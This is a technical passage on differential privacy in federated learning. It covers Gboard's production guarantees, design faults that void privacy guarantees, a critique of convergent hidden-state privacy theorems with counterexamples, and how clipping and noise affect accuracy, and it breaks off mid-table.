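Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, uses small language models to predict and correct words. Its device-level guarantees protect everything one phone contributes. The rule for several records doubles μ for a person who uses two phones.

Google usually reports ρ, the parameter of zero-concentrated differential privacy, another measure suited to Gaussian noise. For the Gaussian mechanism, ρ = μ²/2. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) describes a Spanish model from 2022 as the first production neural network trained directly on user data with an announced formal guarantee. The table converts that model's guarantee and several later ones to μ.

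| Model | Stated guarantee | μ |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish in Spain, 2022 | ρ = 0.81 | 1.27 |
| Portuguese in Portugal, 2023 | ρ = 1.86 | 1.93 |
| English in the US, with secure aggregation, 2023 | ρ = 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Portuguese in Brazil, 2024 | ε = 0.994 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.17 |
| English, trained in secure hardware, 2026 | ρ = 0.215 | 0.66 |

Large populations make strong guarantees easier because each phone needs to contribute less often. Xu and colleagues estimated that Portugal had 0.83 million eligible phones and Brazil had 16.6 million. In Portugal, a phone could take part eight times, with only 54 rounds between contributions. Training the 2024 Brazilian model used over 12,000 phones per round, and each phone could contribute at most twice in 2,000 rounds.

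*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025, every Gboard production language model trained on user data had a differential privacy guarantee. By then, Google was using BLT noise, which a trusted server added.

In September 2026, Daly and colleagues described a system that reduces the need to trust the server. Phones encrypt their training data and upload it to trusted execution environments, which are hardware-protected areas that hide a program's memory from the machine's operator. A key service, which also runs in such hardware, releases the decryption keys only to programs listed in a public log. Outsiders can therefore inspect how the training program clips updates and adds noise. Unlike in the original form of federated learning, the raw data leaves the phone. Google's researchers now define federated learning by clients' control over their data and how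 others use it, rather than by where the computation takes place.

Because the program has all the uploads before training starts, it can spread each phone's contributions evenly. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, the maximum number of contributions per phone fell from eight to three, and the minimum gap between a phone's contributions rose from 561 rounds to 1,822. Reaching ρ = 0.232 then required a noise multiplier of 5.16 instead of 9.54.

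In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, a model with ρ = 0.215 matched the production model, which had ρ = 0.641 (μ = 1.13), on typing speed and on how often users corrected words. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the lower ρ reduces ε from about 7.5 to 4.1. This guarantee is stronger than the production model's but still much weaker than the Brazilian guarantee of 2024.

The new guarantee depends on the hardware, and current trusted execution environments have known security weaknesses. The operator can also see which encrypted uploads enter each round, so Daly and colleagues do not yet claim amplification by sampling. They suggest hiding the selection by shuffling the uploads or loading more uploads than the program uses.

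### Faults that void the guarantee

A system can clip updates and add noise but still provide less privacy than claimed, because the privacy calculation assumes that no other private information affects the output.

Batch normalisation breaks example-level clipping. It rescales each example's internal values using the mean and variance of the whole batch, so changing one example can alter every gradient in the batch. With 50 examples, the sum of the clipped gradients could move by 100C instead of 2C. Clipping a client's whole update still works only if the update includes the running means and variances that the layer stores. If the server averages those separately without noise, they have no protection.

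Another fault comes from weighting clients by how much data they have, as ordinary FedAvg does. Suppose 999 phones hold 500 messages each and one holds a million. That phone receives about two-thirds of the total weight, so zeroing its update can move the average by 0.67C, when the privacy calculation allows for only 0.001C. McMahan and colleagues cap each client's weight at 1. They also divide by the expected total weight, or by the actual total with a set minimum. The designer has to set these numbers without looking at the private counts.

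The clipping norm can also leak information if the designer derives it from raw updates. For example, if C is the length of the longest update, one unusual client can determine C and therefore the amount of noise in the released model. Xu and colleagues describe a private alternative in which each phone reports whether its update is shorter than the current threshold, and the server adds noise to the count before adjusting C. With 6,500 phones and their settings, raising the noise multiplier on the model updates from z = 7 to about 7.0004 is enough to keep the same guarantee. With this adaptive method, a German model made no progress in the first 1,000 rounds. Xu and colleagues used a fixed C, estimated in smaller runs, for their final runs.

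Those smaller runs also used private data. If an engineer trains ten models with μ = 1 each and picks the best, composition gives μ = √10, or about 3.2, for the ten runs and the choice among them. Xu and colleagues disclose that they did a modest amount of such tuning and that their values of ρ cover only the final training runs. They also found that the best learning rate and clipping norm were nearly the same across languages, which suggests that a designer could reuse earlier settings instead of tuning again.

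Recovering from a crash can weaken the guarantee if the server repeats a round on the same updates with fresh noise and releases both results. An observer can then average the two results, so μ for that round rises by a factor of √2. Daly and colleagues prevent this by having the key service record the latest release, so that a restarted program can't release an earlier round again.

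## Whether privacy loss keeps growing with more rounds

Composition assumes that the observer sees every global model, so μ grows in proportion to √T. An outsider who receives only the final model sees much less, and the noise from later rounds may hide what happened in earlier ones. Researchers use hidden-state analysis to try to prove a stronger guarantee against that outsider. It works when every round brings different models closer together. Sun and colleagues extend the claim to deep networks, but their proof contains an error.

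In this section, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate of the averaged model. As before, one round can create a distance of at most γ between two runs and stretch an existing distance by a factor of at most ρ. For a single round, μ₁ = γ/σ. Unless stated otherwise, the examples use γ = 0.001 and σ = 0.01, so μ₁ = 0.1.

### How later noise hides an earlier difference

Suppose the changed client takes part only in the first of T rounds, and no round increases the distance between models, so ρ is at most 1. After the first round, the two runs differ by at most γ. An observer who sees the model at that point must detect this difference through noise of standard deviation σ, which gives μ₁.

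If the observer sees the model only after round T, more noise hides the difference. In the simplest case, every later round moves both models by the same vector, so the difference stays at γ while the standard deviation of the accumulated noise grows to σ√T, and μ falls to μ₁/√T.

Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*, proved that this simple case is the worst one. Real training steps can distort the cloud of possible models in complicated ways, but steps that never increase the distance between two points cannot pull the two clouds apart again. The result uses Rényi differential privacy, a related measure that is proportional to μ² for Gaussian noise.

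A record's privacy guarantee therefore depends on when training uses it. In a single pass over n records, the record used at step t has μ = μ₁/√(n + 1 − t). With 100 steps and μ₁ = 1, the first record has μ = 0.1 and the last has μ = 1. The order can be public, unlike in amplification by sampling. Feldman and colleagues suggest finishing with public data, so that later noise protects every private record. With 99 public steps at the end, even the last private record has μ = 0.1.

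### Charging the difference to the noise

In federated training, the changed client usually contributes many times, and each contribution can create a new difference between the two training runs. *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy* (Bok, Su and Altschuler, 2024) handles this case with a third training run that exists only in the proof.

Let wₜ be the model trained on D and w′ₜ the model trained on D′. One round applies the map φ to the first and φ′ to the second, then adds noise. The third run, w̃ₜ, starts with the second run and ends with the first. In each round,

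w̃ₜ₊₁ = λφ(wₜ) + (1 − λ)φ′(w̃ₜ) + noise,

where the noise is the same as in the first run. The share λ lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from round to round. In the last round it is 1, so w̃_T equals w_T.

Let zₜ be the distance between wₜ and w̃ₜ. Before the noise, the next round's two candidate models, φ(wₜ) and φ′(w̃ₜ), are at most ρzₜ + γ apart. The proof splits this distance into two parts:

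- The share λ, of length aₜ₊₁ = λ(ρzₜ + γ), pushes the third run away from where φ′ alone would have taken it. The noise has to hide this push.
- The rest, zₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)(ρzₜ + γ), remains as the distance between the first and third runs, and the next round inherits it.

To see what the push costs, compare the third run with the second. Both apply φ′ to their current model and add noise, and only the third run also receives the push. Applying the same map to two models cannot make them easier to tell apart. The round therefore adds the privacy loss of a Gaussian mechanism with sensitivity aₜ₊₁, and the whole run has

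μ = √(a₁² + … + a_T²)/σ.

Because the third run ends at w_T, this value limits how well anyone can distinguish w_T from w′_T.

Setting λ = 1 in every round counts each new difference toward the privacy loss immediately. Every a then equals γ, which gives the ordinary composition result, μ₁√T. A smaller λ leaves part of the difference to be counted in later rounds. If ρ is below 1, that part shrinks before it is counted.

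### The bound for a contracting map

The two parts of the split always add up to the whole, so

aₜ₊₁ + zₜ₊₁ = ρzₜ + γ.

The distance z is 0 at the start and at the end. Applying the equation round after round therefore gives

a_T + ρa_{T−1} + … + ρ^(T−1)a₁ = γ(1 + ρ + … + ρ^(T−1)).

The best guarantee comes from the charges with the smallest sum of squares. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is smallest when each aₜ is proportional to its coefficient, ρ^(T−t). For ρ below 1, values of λ between 0 and 1 produce exactly these charges, and the result is

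μ = μ₁ √[(1 + ρ)(1 − ρ^T)/((1 − ρ)(1 + ρ^T))].

The earlier example with a strongly convex loss had ρ = 0.951. The table compares the two analyses for that value.

| Rounds | Composition | Final model only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 10.00 | 0.63 |

The limit on privacy loss is μ₁√[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)], which here equals the loss from composing about 40 rounds. Training for longer does not raise the target's privacy loss against an outsider above this limit.

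Stability alone gives a weaker privacy guarantee. The distance between the two runs levels off at about 0.02, and dividing that by the last round's noise of 0.01 gives a μ of about 2. The full analysis also counts the noise from earlier rounds that is still in the model, which lowers μ to 0.63.

Bok and colleagues show that this bound is exact. If φ multiplies the model by ρ, and φ′ does the same and then adds a fixed vector of length γ, both final models are Gaussian and the formula gives their μ exactly. They prove similar bounds for training on a fixed cycle of batches and on random batches.

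They also tested the fixed-cycle version on regularised logistic regression for handwritten digits. The table gives ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ for the same training runs under three analyses.

| Passes over the data | Composition | Earlier hidden-state bound | Bok and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.5 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 49.9 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| 200 | 83.8 | 9.9 | 7.6 |

Training for 200 passes instead of 50 raised test accuracy from 90.1% to 91.4%. The new bound was still rising after 200 passes, but an ε of 7.6 is a much stronger privacy guarantee than an ε of 83.8.

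### Two theorems for non-convex losses

Sun and colleagues (ICLR 2026) apply shifted interpolation to federated averaging. They assume each client's loss is L-smooth but not that it is convex. Clients clip their gradients and add noise before uploading. Theorem 3 covers FedAvg with four learning-rate schedules, and Theorem 4 covers FedProx with proximal weight α. The table restates the theorems in terms of μ₁, the value of μ for the first round under each method.

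| Method | Learning rate | ρ | Stated limit of μ for many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg (3a) | Constant | (1 + ηL)^K | μ₁√[(ρ + 1)/(ρ − 1)] |
| FedAvg (3b) | Falls within each round, then resets | (1 + K)^(cηL), with c between 1 and 1.543 | μ₁√[(ρ + 1)/(ρ − 1)] |
| FedAvg (3c) | η/t in round t | Falls towards 1 | √2 μ₁ |
| FedAvg (3d) | Falls at every step | Falls towards 1 | A fixed multiple of μ₁ |
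| FedProx (4) | Any non-increasing | α/(α − L), with α > L | μ₁√[(2α − L)/L] |

If these limits held, anyone could train a deep network for as long as they liked without weakening the guarantee for the final model. Sun and colleagues call the result the first convergent privacy analysis of federated learning for non-convex functions.

For a constant learning rate, the bound after T rounds is

μ = μ₁ √[(ρ + 1)(ρ^T − 1)/((ρ − 1)(ρ^T + 1))].

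This is the formula for contracting maps, but with ρ above 1 instead of below it. Replacing ρ with 1/ρ doesn't change its value, so a map that can stretch distances by 61% gets the same guarantee as one that always shrinks them by 38%. In the running example, the limit is 0.21 for the non-convex loss, which has ρ = 1.61, and 0.63 for the strongly convex loss, which is much more stable.

The bound also improves as L grows. Any loss that is 10-smooth is also 1,000-smooth, because L is only an upper limit on how fast the gradient changes. A designer could therefore quote L = 1,000 for the same training run and lower the bound from 0.21 to 0.10, the value for a single round, so the derivation must contain an error.

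### Where the proof fails

The error is in the choice of λ. When ρ is above 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz solution puts the largest charges in the first rounds, before differences have time to grow. But the difference in the first round is only γ, and the charge cannot exceed it because the share is at most 1.

For T = 2 and ρ = 2, the solution is a₁ = 1.2γ and a₂ = 0.6γ. The squares add up to 1.8γ², slightly less than the 2γ² from composition. Having a₁ = 1.2γ in the first round means setting λ to 1.2, and the equation for the remaining distance then gives z₁ = −0.2γ.

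With λ = 1.2, the third run overshoots the first and ends up 0.2γ away on the other side. The second round can stretch this distance to 0.4γ and add a new difference of γ. A distance cannot be negative, so the 0.4γ cannot be subtracted from the new difference, and the last term can be as large as 1.4γ instead of 0.6γ. The squares then add up to 3.4γ², which is worse than composition.

No permitted choice of λ does better than composition. If λ stays between 0 and 1 and ρ is at least 1, then

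aₜ₊₁ + zₜ₊₁ = ρzₜ + γ ≥ zₜ + γ.

Summing this over all rounds gives a₁ + … + a_T ≥ Tγ. The sum of the squared charges is therefore at least Tγ², with equality when every charge is γ. Then λ = 1 in every round, which is composition again.

Sun and colleagues restrict λ when they define the third run. In the appendix, they take the minimum from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and write that λ has become the condition for equality, but they do not check whether any permitted λ meets that condition. Without this check, the argument does not establish the guarantee, because the minimum is valid only if a permitted λ reaches it. Bok and colleagues keep λ between 0 and 1 and prove their lemma only for ρ below 1.

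A simple counterexample shows that the conclusion is false, as well as the proof being flawed. Suppose that every client's loss is linear in a single parameter w. Its gradient is constant, so the loss is L-smooth for every positive L. Let the changed client hold one example, whose gradient is C in D and −C in D′. Each round then moves the two runs apart by another γ = 2ηCK/m.

After T rounds the final models are Tγ apart, and the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of σ√T. The final model alone therefore has

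μ = Tγ/(σ√T) = μ₁√T,

exactly as much as composition allows. After 10,000 rounds μ is 10, although Theorem 3 puts it at no more than 0.21.

The straight-line losses in this example are convex, but they become non-convex if we add 0.1C cos v to every client's loss, where v is a second parameter. If we also reduce the two original gradients to 0.9C and −0.9C, every client's gradient stays shorter than C, so clipping has no effect and w behaves as before. After 10,000 rounds, μ is 9.

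The same losses are a counterexample to Theorem 4. FedProx pulls each client towards the global model of its own run, which shortens each run's step but does not bring the runs closer together. With a linear loss, the distance between the runs again grows by the same amount every round.

The results for constant learning rates, for rates that reset each round and for FedProx are therefore false as stated. ρ is only an upper limit on how much a loss stretches distances, so a guarantee must also cover losses that stretch them less. Bok and colleagues had already pointed out that for losses that do not stretch distances at all, the privacy loss diverges if nothing confines the model.

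### Learning rates that fall over time

Theorems 3(c) and 3(d) survive, but they follow from composition without any hidden-state argument. If the learning rate in round t is η/t, that round has μ = μ₁/t. Composition gives

μ = μ₁√(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/T²),

which never exceeds 1.29μ₁. This is a slightly better limit than the theorem's √2 μ₁, and it also holds against someone who sees every global model.

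The drawback is that the updates shrink while the noise does not. In the example with 100 clients, the updates can move the model by at most 0.49 in total over 10,000 rounds, while the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. If the clients reduced their noise along with the learning rate, the privacy loss in each round would again be μ₁, and the total would grow as √T.

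Sun and colleagues also support their theory with attacks on trained models. In one test, an attacker tried to identify ten target clients among 100. With noise of 0.1, the success rate stayed between 20% and 40% from round 200 to round 1,000. With noise of 0.01, it rose from 40% to 70%, peaking at the end. Each target counts for ten percentage points, so the test is too coarse to establish a plateau. The attacker also intercepted parameters during communication, but the theorems cover only the final model.

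### A loss that remembers every round

Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, had already shown that hiding the intermediate models does not help for every non-convex loss. The paper constructs a loss for DP-SGD that makes the model keep a record of its own training. At each step, the gradient does three things:

1. It splits the current parameter into a multiple of 10, which stores the evidence collected so far, and a small remainder, which contains the latest noisy step.
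2. It computes from the remainder how strongly the latest step suggests that a particular record is in the data.
3. It adds this evidence to the stored total and deletes the remainder to make room for the next step.

The evidence is a log-likelihood ratio, which the best possible test would add up if it saw every intermediate model. The loss stores a value of 0.37 as 370, which is large enough to remain readable despite the noise. Clipping would prevent a single record from contributing such a large number, so the construction spreads it over 10 billion dummy records. An attacker then reads the total from the final model.

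Annamalai trained the model 5,000 times with a given record and 5,000 times without it. For guarantees of ε = 1, 2, 4 and 10, the leakage measured from the final model matched the limit for an observer who sees every step.

When training samples records at random, hiding the intermediate models does improve privacy with a linear loss. The final model depends on how many times a record was used but not on when, whereas someone who sees every step can look for the record in each one. Annamalai's loss removes this benefit by processing each step as it happens.

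The rounding makes the gradient jump, so the loss is not L-smooth and does not by itself contradict Sun and colleagues. The loss is also highly artificial. Annamalai leaves open whether the losses used to train neural networks have some property that makes the final model safer than the full sequence.

### Confining the model to a bounded region

Some proofs that privacy loss converges for non-convex losses are sound. *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* proves convergence when training keeps the model within a bounded region. The proof requires only that the gradient be Hölder continuous, a weaker condition than smoothness.

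If the region has diameter D, the two runs are never more than D apart. The third run can therefore start shortly before the end, with an initial distance of at most D, so only the last few rounds add to the privacy loss.

For convex losses, *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* used this idea to show that the loss stops growing, and Bok and colleagues sharpened the bound. Starting k rounds before the end gives

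μ = (γ√k + D/√k)/σ.

The bound is smallest at k = D/γ, where μ = 2√(γD)/σ. With D = 1 and the values used above, μ is 6.3, which is too high to guarantee much privacy. The bound is tighter than the one from composition only after 4,000 rounds.

With a smooth non-convex loss and ρ = 1.61, the same method bounds the privacy loss at about 126 if the third run starts twelve rounds before the end. This bound holds for any number of rounds, but composition gives a smaller one for the first 1.6 million rounds. Lowering the bound to 1 would require adding noise to every coordinate in every round with a standard deviation of 1.26, which is larger than the diameter of the region.

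For smooth losses, the sound results assume that the models stay in a bounded region, and the false ones do not. In the linear example, nothing confines the models, so the distance between the runs grows without limit. Annamalai's loss has neither a smooth gradient nor a bounded region. Sun and colleagues do not assume a bounded region because the assumption seldom matches how people train models. That criticism is fair, but without the assumption their bound has nothing to replace contraction.

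### Who benefits from a hidden-state guarantee

Even a correct hidden-state bound does not apply to what clients can learn, because they receive intermediate models during training. Feldman and colleagues note that the secrecy their analysis requires rules out the standard practice of sharing intermediate updates.

Sun and colleagues say their analysis concerns the privacy of the global model when the server sends it back to the clients. But the clients receive many global models, and the theorems cover only the last one.

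A client that joins only some rounds falls between these two cases. Each time the client sees a global model, the analysis has to start again from that model, because the client knows it exactly. The noise in the rounds the client misses still helps protect privacy. For the strongly convex example, the guarantees after 10,000 rounds are as follows.

| Observer | Models seen | μ |
|---|---|---|
| Server, or clients that pool what they see | All 10,000 | 10 |
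| Client that joins every hundredth round | 100 | 6.3 |
| Outsider | The final one | 0.63 |

The occasional client sees only 1% of the models, but its μ is much closer to the server's than to the outsider's. Between two consecutive visits, μ almost reaches its limit of 0.63, and the 100 intervals compose to about 0.63 × √100 = 6.3. Publishing intermediate checkpoints weakens the privacy guarantee against the outsider in the same way.

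Hidden-state analysis is more useful in decentralised training, where no server distributes each new model to everyone. *From Noisy Fixed-Point Iterations to Private ADMM for Centralized and Federated Learning* (2023) applies amplification by iteration to ADMM, an optimisation method that divides a problem among several parties. According to its summary, if revealing a step immediately would give a privacy loss of ε, revealing only the model k steps later gives a loss of about ε/k. This ε is a Rényi loss, so μ falls by a factor of √k.

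Suppose that 1,000 users pass a model around a ring, and each takes one noisy step that has μ₁ = 1 and never increases distances. Each user's data then has a guarantee of μ = 1 against the next user, who receives the model immediately, and μ = 0.1 against a user 100 places further on. After ten laps, these values rise to 3.2 and 0.32. Privacy is therefore weakest against the next user in the ring, and if that neighbour shares the models it receives, the stronger guarantee against distant users no longer applies.

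## What clipping and noise cost in accuracy

In ordinary FedAvg, the server moves the model by the clients' average update. In a private round, clipping distorts this average and noise blurs it. Suppose m clients take part, chosen at random from a large population whose average update is ū. The server then moves the model by

(clip(u₁) + … + clip(uₘ))/m + noise,

where the noise has standard deviation zC/m in each of the d coordinates. The expected squared distance between this step and ū is

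‖b‖² + V/m + dz²C²/m².

The vector b is the clipping bias, the population's average clipped update minus ū. The term V/m is the sampling error, present because m clients do not represent the population exactly. V is the variance of the clipped updates and is at most C². The last term is the privacy noise. The three terms add because the noise has mean zero and does not depend on the clients' data.

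With C = 1 and 1,000 clients, the sampling error has a typical length of at most 0.03. Bias and noise are often much larger.

### Clipping bias

Suppose three clients have the updates 4, −1 and −1. Their mean is 0.67. Clipping at C = 1 shortens the first update to 1 and leaves the others unchanged, so the mean becomes −0.33 and the model moves in the opposite direction, even before the server adds noise.

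If all three updates were 4, clipping would reduce their mean to 1. The step would be too short but in the right direction, and extra rounds could make up the distance. Clipping does harm when clients differ, because long updates lose influence relative to short ones.

Extra rounds do not remove this bias. Suppose the three clients have losses ½(w − 4)², ½(w + 1)² and ½(w + 1)², and each client trains until it reaches its own minimum. Starting from w = 0, their updates are 4, −1 and −1. Without clipping, the model reaches 0.67, the minimum of the average loss, in one round. With clipping at C = 1, it moves to −0.33, then to −0.44, and settles at −0.5, where the clipped updates of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 cancel.

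A lower learning rate can help when clients clip whole updates. If each client moves only a tenth of the way to its minimum, the first updates are 0.4, −0.1 and −0.1, clipping has no effect, and the model converges to 0.67. *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves that for any linear regression problem and any C, some learning rate and number of local steps lead clipped FedAvg to the right solution. Under differential privacy, however, the updates are ten times smaller but the noise is the same size. Dividing C by ten as well would reduce the noise but bring back the bias.

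When clients clip each example's gradient, a lower learning rate does not help, because clipping comes before the multiplication by the learning rate. Chen, Liang and Tu (2026), in *When Differential Privacy Meets Wireless Federated Learning*, bound the length of the average gradient that training can reach. Their bound contains a term proportional to

min(σ_l + σ_g, (σ_l² + σ_g²)/C),

where σ_l measures how much gradients vary within a client and σ_g how much they vary between clients. Neither the number of rounds nor the learning rate appears in it. If σ_l and σ_g are both 1, raising C from 1 to 10 reduces the term from 2 to 0.2. Their proof builds on Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *An improved analysis of per-sample and per-update clipping in federated learning*, who give a convergence guarantee for FedAvg with any clipping threshold.

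Theorists often avoid the clipping bias by letting the clipping threshold C grow with the length of training. Vatan Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD*, point out that the privacy noise then has to grow too. They keep C fixed and prove that training converges to a neighbourhood of the optimum. Clipping and noise both contribute to the size of this neighbourhood, and a designer can balance the two contributions.

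Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of clipping without noise. They set C to half the average update length and compared clients that held similar data with clients that held different data. The table gives their results for AlexNet.

| Images | Clients' data | Accuracy without clipping | Drop from clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | Similar | 98.2% | 0.2% |
| EMNIST | Different | 95.6% | 3.6% |
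| CIFAR-10 | Similar | 66.0% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Different | 57.1% | 7.3% |

These drops in accuracy are modest for such severe clipping. Zhang and colleagues found that clipped FedAvg can work surprisingly well even when clients' data differ greatly, partly because several popular networks produce similar updates on different data.

They also show that clipping can reduce a bias that FedAvg already has. For example, the sum of the losses ½(w − 4)², ½(2w − 1)² and ½(6w + 1)² is lowest at w = 0. If every client trains to its own minimum, plain FedAvg settles at 1.44, and clipping at C = 1 reduces this to 0.67. Long local training gives too much weight to the client whose minimum is far away, and clipping limits the size of that client's update. With a single local step, clipping adds bias instead, because plain FedAvg finds 0 and the clipped version settles at 0.5.

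### How noise grows with the model

The noise in the average has a typical length of

√d · zC/m.

With 1,000 clients, a clipping threshold of C = 1, a noise multiplier of z = 10 and a million parameters, the noise in the average update has a length of about 1,000 × 10/1,000 = 10, although the average update before noise has a length of at most 1. With 100,000 clients and the same guarantee, the noise has a length of about 0.1.

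Training can still succeed when the noise is ten times as long as the update, because the noise points in a random direction. Its standard deviation along any one direction is only zC/m = 0.01, so an average update of length 1 is a hundred times as large as the noise along its own direction. The rest of the noise is at right angles to the update.

The damage from noise depends on how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If the noise has standard deviation s in each coordinate, it raises the loss on average by about ½s² times the sum of the curvatures over all d directions. With s = 0.01, d = 1,000,000 and a curvature of 1 in every direction, one round of noise raises the loss by ½ × 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 50. If only 1,000 directions have a curvature of 1 and the others are flat, the rise is 0.05. Noise in a curved direction also creates a gradient that later rounds use to correct it,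 while noise in flat directions accumulates but hardly affects the loss.

Training for more rounds does not by itself overcome the noise if the privacy parameter μ is held fixed. Over T rounds, updates that agree add up in proportion to T, while independent noise of a constant scale adds up in proportion to √T. But keeping μ fixed requires the noise multiplier z to grow in proportion to √T, so the total noise also grows in proportion to T and the advantage is cancelled.

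Liu and colleagues' results in their work on DP-FedPGN suggest that the number of parameters alone is a poor guide to accuracy under differential privacy. They used DP-FedAvg to train three networks on CIFAR-10, with very different mixtures of classes on each client. After 300 rounds, accuracy was 45.5% with ResNet-10 and 38.7% with the larger ResNet-18. ViT-Base, a much larger network pretrained on public images, reached 83.1% after only 100 rounds. A pretrained model starts close to a good solution, so the private updates don't have to improve it as much.

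### A federation of five clients

Small federations have few clients to share the noise. In *Fed-IGTD*, Chushig-Muzo, Milara and colleagues (2026) converted five tabular datasets of 208 to 4,898 records into small images and split each among five clients. All clients took part in each of 15 rounds, and the researchers varied z from 0.0001 to 12.

A guarantee of μ = 1 over 15 rounds requires z = √15, or about 3.9. With five clients, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.77C per parameter. The network's two convolutional layers alone have about 4,800 parameters, so the noise is more than 50 times as long as the longest average update that clipping allows.

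The researchers recorded the share of updates that exceeded C, along with macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives rare and common classes equal weight. On the diabetes, credit and wine datasets, stronger privacy came with more clipping and lower macro-F1. On sonar signals, the clipped share fell only from 46% to 44%, while macro-F1 fell from about 0.74 to 0.40. On radar data, the clipped share peaked at 48% and then fell to 40%, while macro-F1 fell from about 0.95 to 0.27.

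Chushig-Muzo and colleagues attribute these results mainly to noise in their abstract, citing an ablation study that the paper does not report, but in their discussion they call clipping the primary cause on the larger datasets. Noise is the better supported explanation because C was fixed for each dataset, so only the noise changed along each curve. Where clipping increased, it was probably because noise pushed the global model off course and clients sent longer updates to correct it.

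The same paper tested privacy noise on a single step before training, in which clients share statistics that determine the layout of the images. The noise had little effect on accuracy even at ε = 0.5. The clients release those statistics only once, and a poor layout may not affect the classifier much.

### Choosing the clipping norm

A larger C reduces the bias but increases the noise in proportion to C. The table extends the earlier example, with updates of 4, −1 and −1, to a population where a third of all clients send 4 along one direction and the rest send −1. The model has 10,000 parameters and z = 10. The table shows the typical distance between the private step and the true average, leaving out the small sampling error.

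| C | Clipping bias | Total error, 1,000 clients | Total error, 10,000 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 2.11 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0 | 4.00 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0 | 8.00 | 0.80 |

With 10,000 clients, C = 4 is the best of these values. With 1,000 clients, the smallest C is best, but not updating the model at all would give an error of 0.67, which is smaller than the error from any of the private steps.

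Updates usually change in length during training, so a clipping threshold C that suits the first rounds may not suit the last. Adaptive clipping adjusts C to track a chosen quantile of the update lengths, often the median. To track the median, the server lowers C when more than half of the updates are shorter than C and raises it when fewer than half are.

The server can estimate the quantile from a noisy count, as in the keyboard training described earlier. Bu and Liu (2025), in *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy*, object that this uses some of the privacy budget and so lowers accuracy. With thousands of phones per round, the effect is negligible because the count is a single number and its noise does not grow with d. The effect is larger with five clients, because noise that hides one client's answer also hides most of the count.

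Setting the clipping threshold C to a quantile of the update lengths controls how many updates are shortened, but not how much clipping changes their average. In the example, the median length is 1, so median clipping sets C = 1 and reverses the step. The method works best when long updates point in roughly the same direction as short ones.

Bu and Liu instead rescale every gradient to length 1, which avoids the privacy loss from tuning C because there is no C to choose. They study central training, but the same idea applies to client updates. Rescaling doesn't remove the bias. In the example, the three updates become 1, −1 and −1, so the step still reverses.

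Some adaptive methods also leave out part of the privacy loss. In *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (Wei, Jammine and Nait-Abdesselam, 2026), each client clips every layer's gradients at their median length and adds Laplace noise in proportion to that median, so the noise level depends on the private data. If replacing one record changes the median, the two noise distributions have different widths, and the ratio of their probabilities grows without limit far from zero, which the stated ε does not account for.

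Wei and colleagues report that their method raised R², the share of variance a model explains, from 0.967 to 0.9996. The task was to learn y = x₁ + x₂ + 1 from 10,000 artificial examples, so the result is weak evidence about deep networks. They used ε = 0.1 per layer in each round, which by simple addition comes to ε = 227 for one layer over 2,270 rounds.

Chushig-Muzo and colleagues chose C using a three-round trial without noise, which also leaks information. Auddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar leak in their simulations and suggest allocating μ/10 to choosing C. By the composition rule, training could then still use 0.995μ, so accounting for the choice would require only slightly more noise in training.

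### Error feedback

With error feedback, a client later sends the part of its update that clipping removed. In the simplest form, it adds that part to its next update. But if the clipping threshold is 1 and the client's update is 4 in every round, the client would send 1 each round and carry over 3, then 6, then 9, and would never catch up.

A better version clips the difference between each client's update and a running estimate of it, instead of the whole update. Each client starts its estimate vᵢ at zero. In each round it sends clip(uᵢ − vᵢ) and adds the same vector to vᵢ. The server tracks the average estimate by adding up the messages, and uses it as its step. If the updates stay at 4, −1 and −1 and C = 1, the average estimate is −0.33 in the first round, then 0, then 0.33. In the fourth round it reaches the true average, 0.67, and the bias is gone.

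Each message still has length at most C, so the privacy guarantee per round does not change. But the server also adds up the noise in the messages, so after 100 rounds the average estimate contains ten times as much noise as a single round. The clients must also store their estimates and return often enough to keep them up to date. This suits hospitals better than phones, because many phones train rarely or never.

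Islamov and colleagues (2025) combine error feedback with clipping and momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next. Vatan Khah and colleagues note that the Islamov proof, unlike many others, allows clipping to take effect, but it requires very large errors in the stochastic gradients to be extremely rare.

### Methods that seek flat minima

Noise changes the parameters, which raises the loss less where the loss has little curvature. Several methods therefore guide training towards flat minima.

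Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023) propose DP-FedSAM in *Towards the Flatter Landscape and Better Generalization in Federated Learning*. In each local step, the client shifts its model a short distance in the direction that raises its loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original model. Shi and colleagues argue that this leads to flatter local models and shorter updates, so clipping removes less. The method relies on the average of flat local models also being flat, and each step requires two gradients.

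Liu and colleagues dispute that assumption for clients with different data. In DP-FedPGN, clients take the short trial move along the previous round's noisy global step, which they all share. With the paper's settings, each local step then combines 30% of the new gradient with 70% of that global step. The global step is already private, so the client removes it from the update before clipping, which leaves only the new part to fit within C, and adds it back afterwards.

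The table shows the test accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several privacy levels. Training used 500 clients, 10% of which took part in each round. In the last row, the server also smooths the noisy step by averaging neighbouring coordinates, which does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

| Method | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy (ε = ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-FedAvg | 29.4% | 42.4% | 80.9% |
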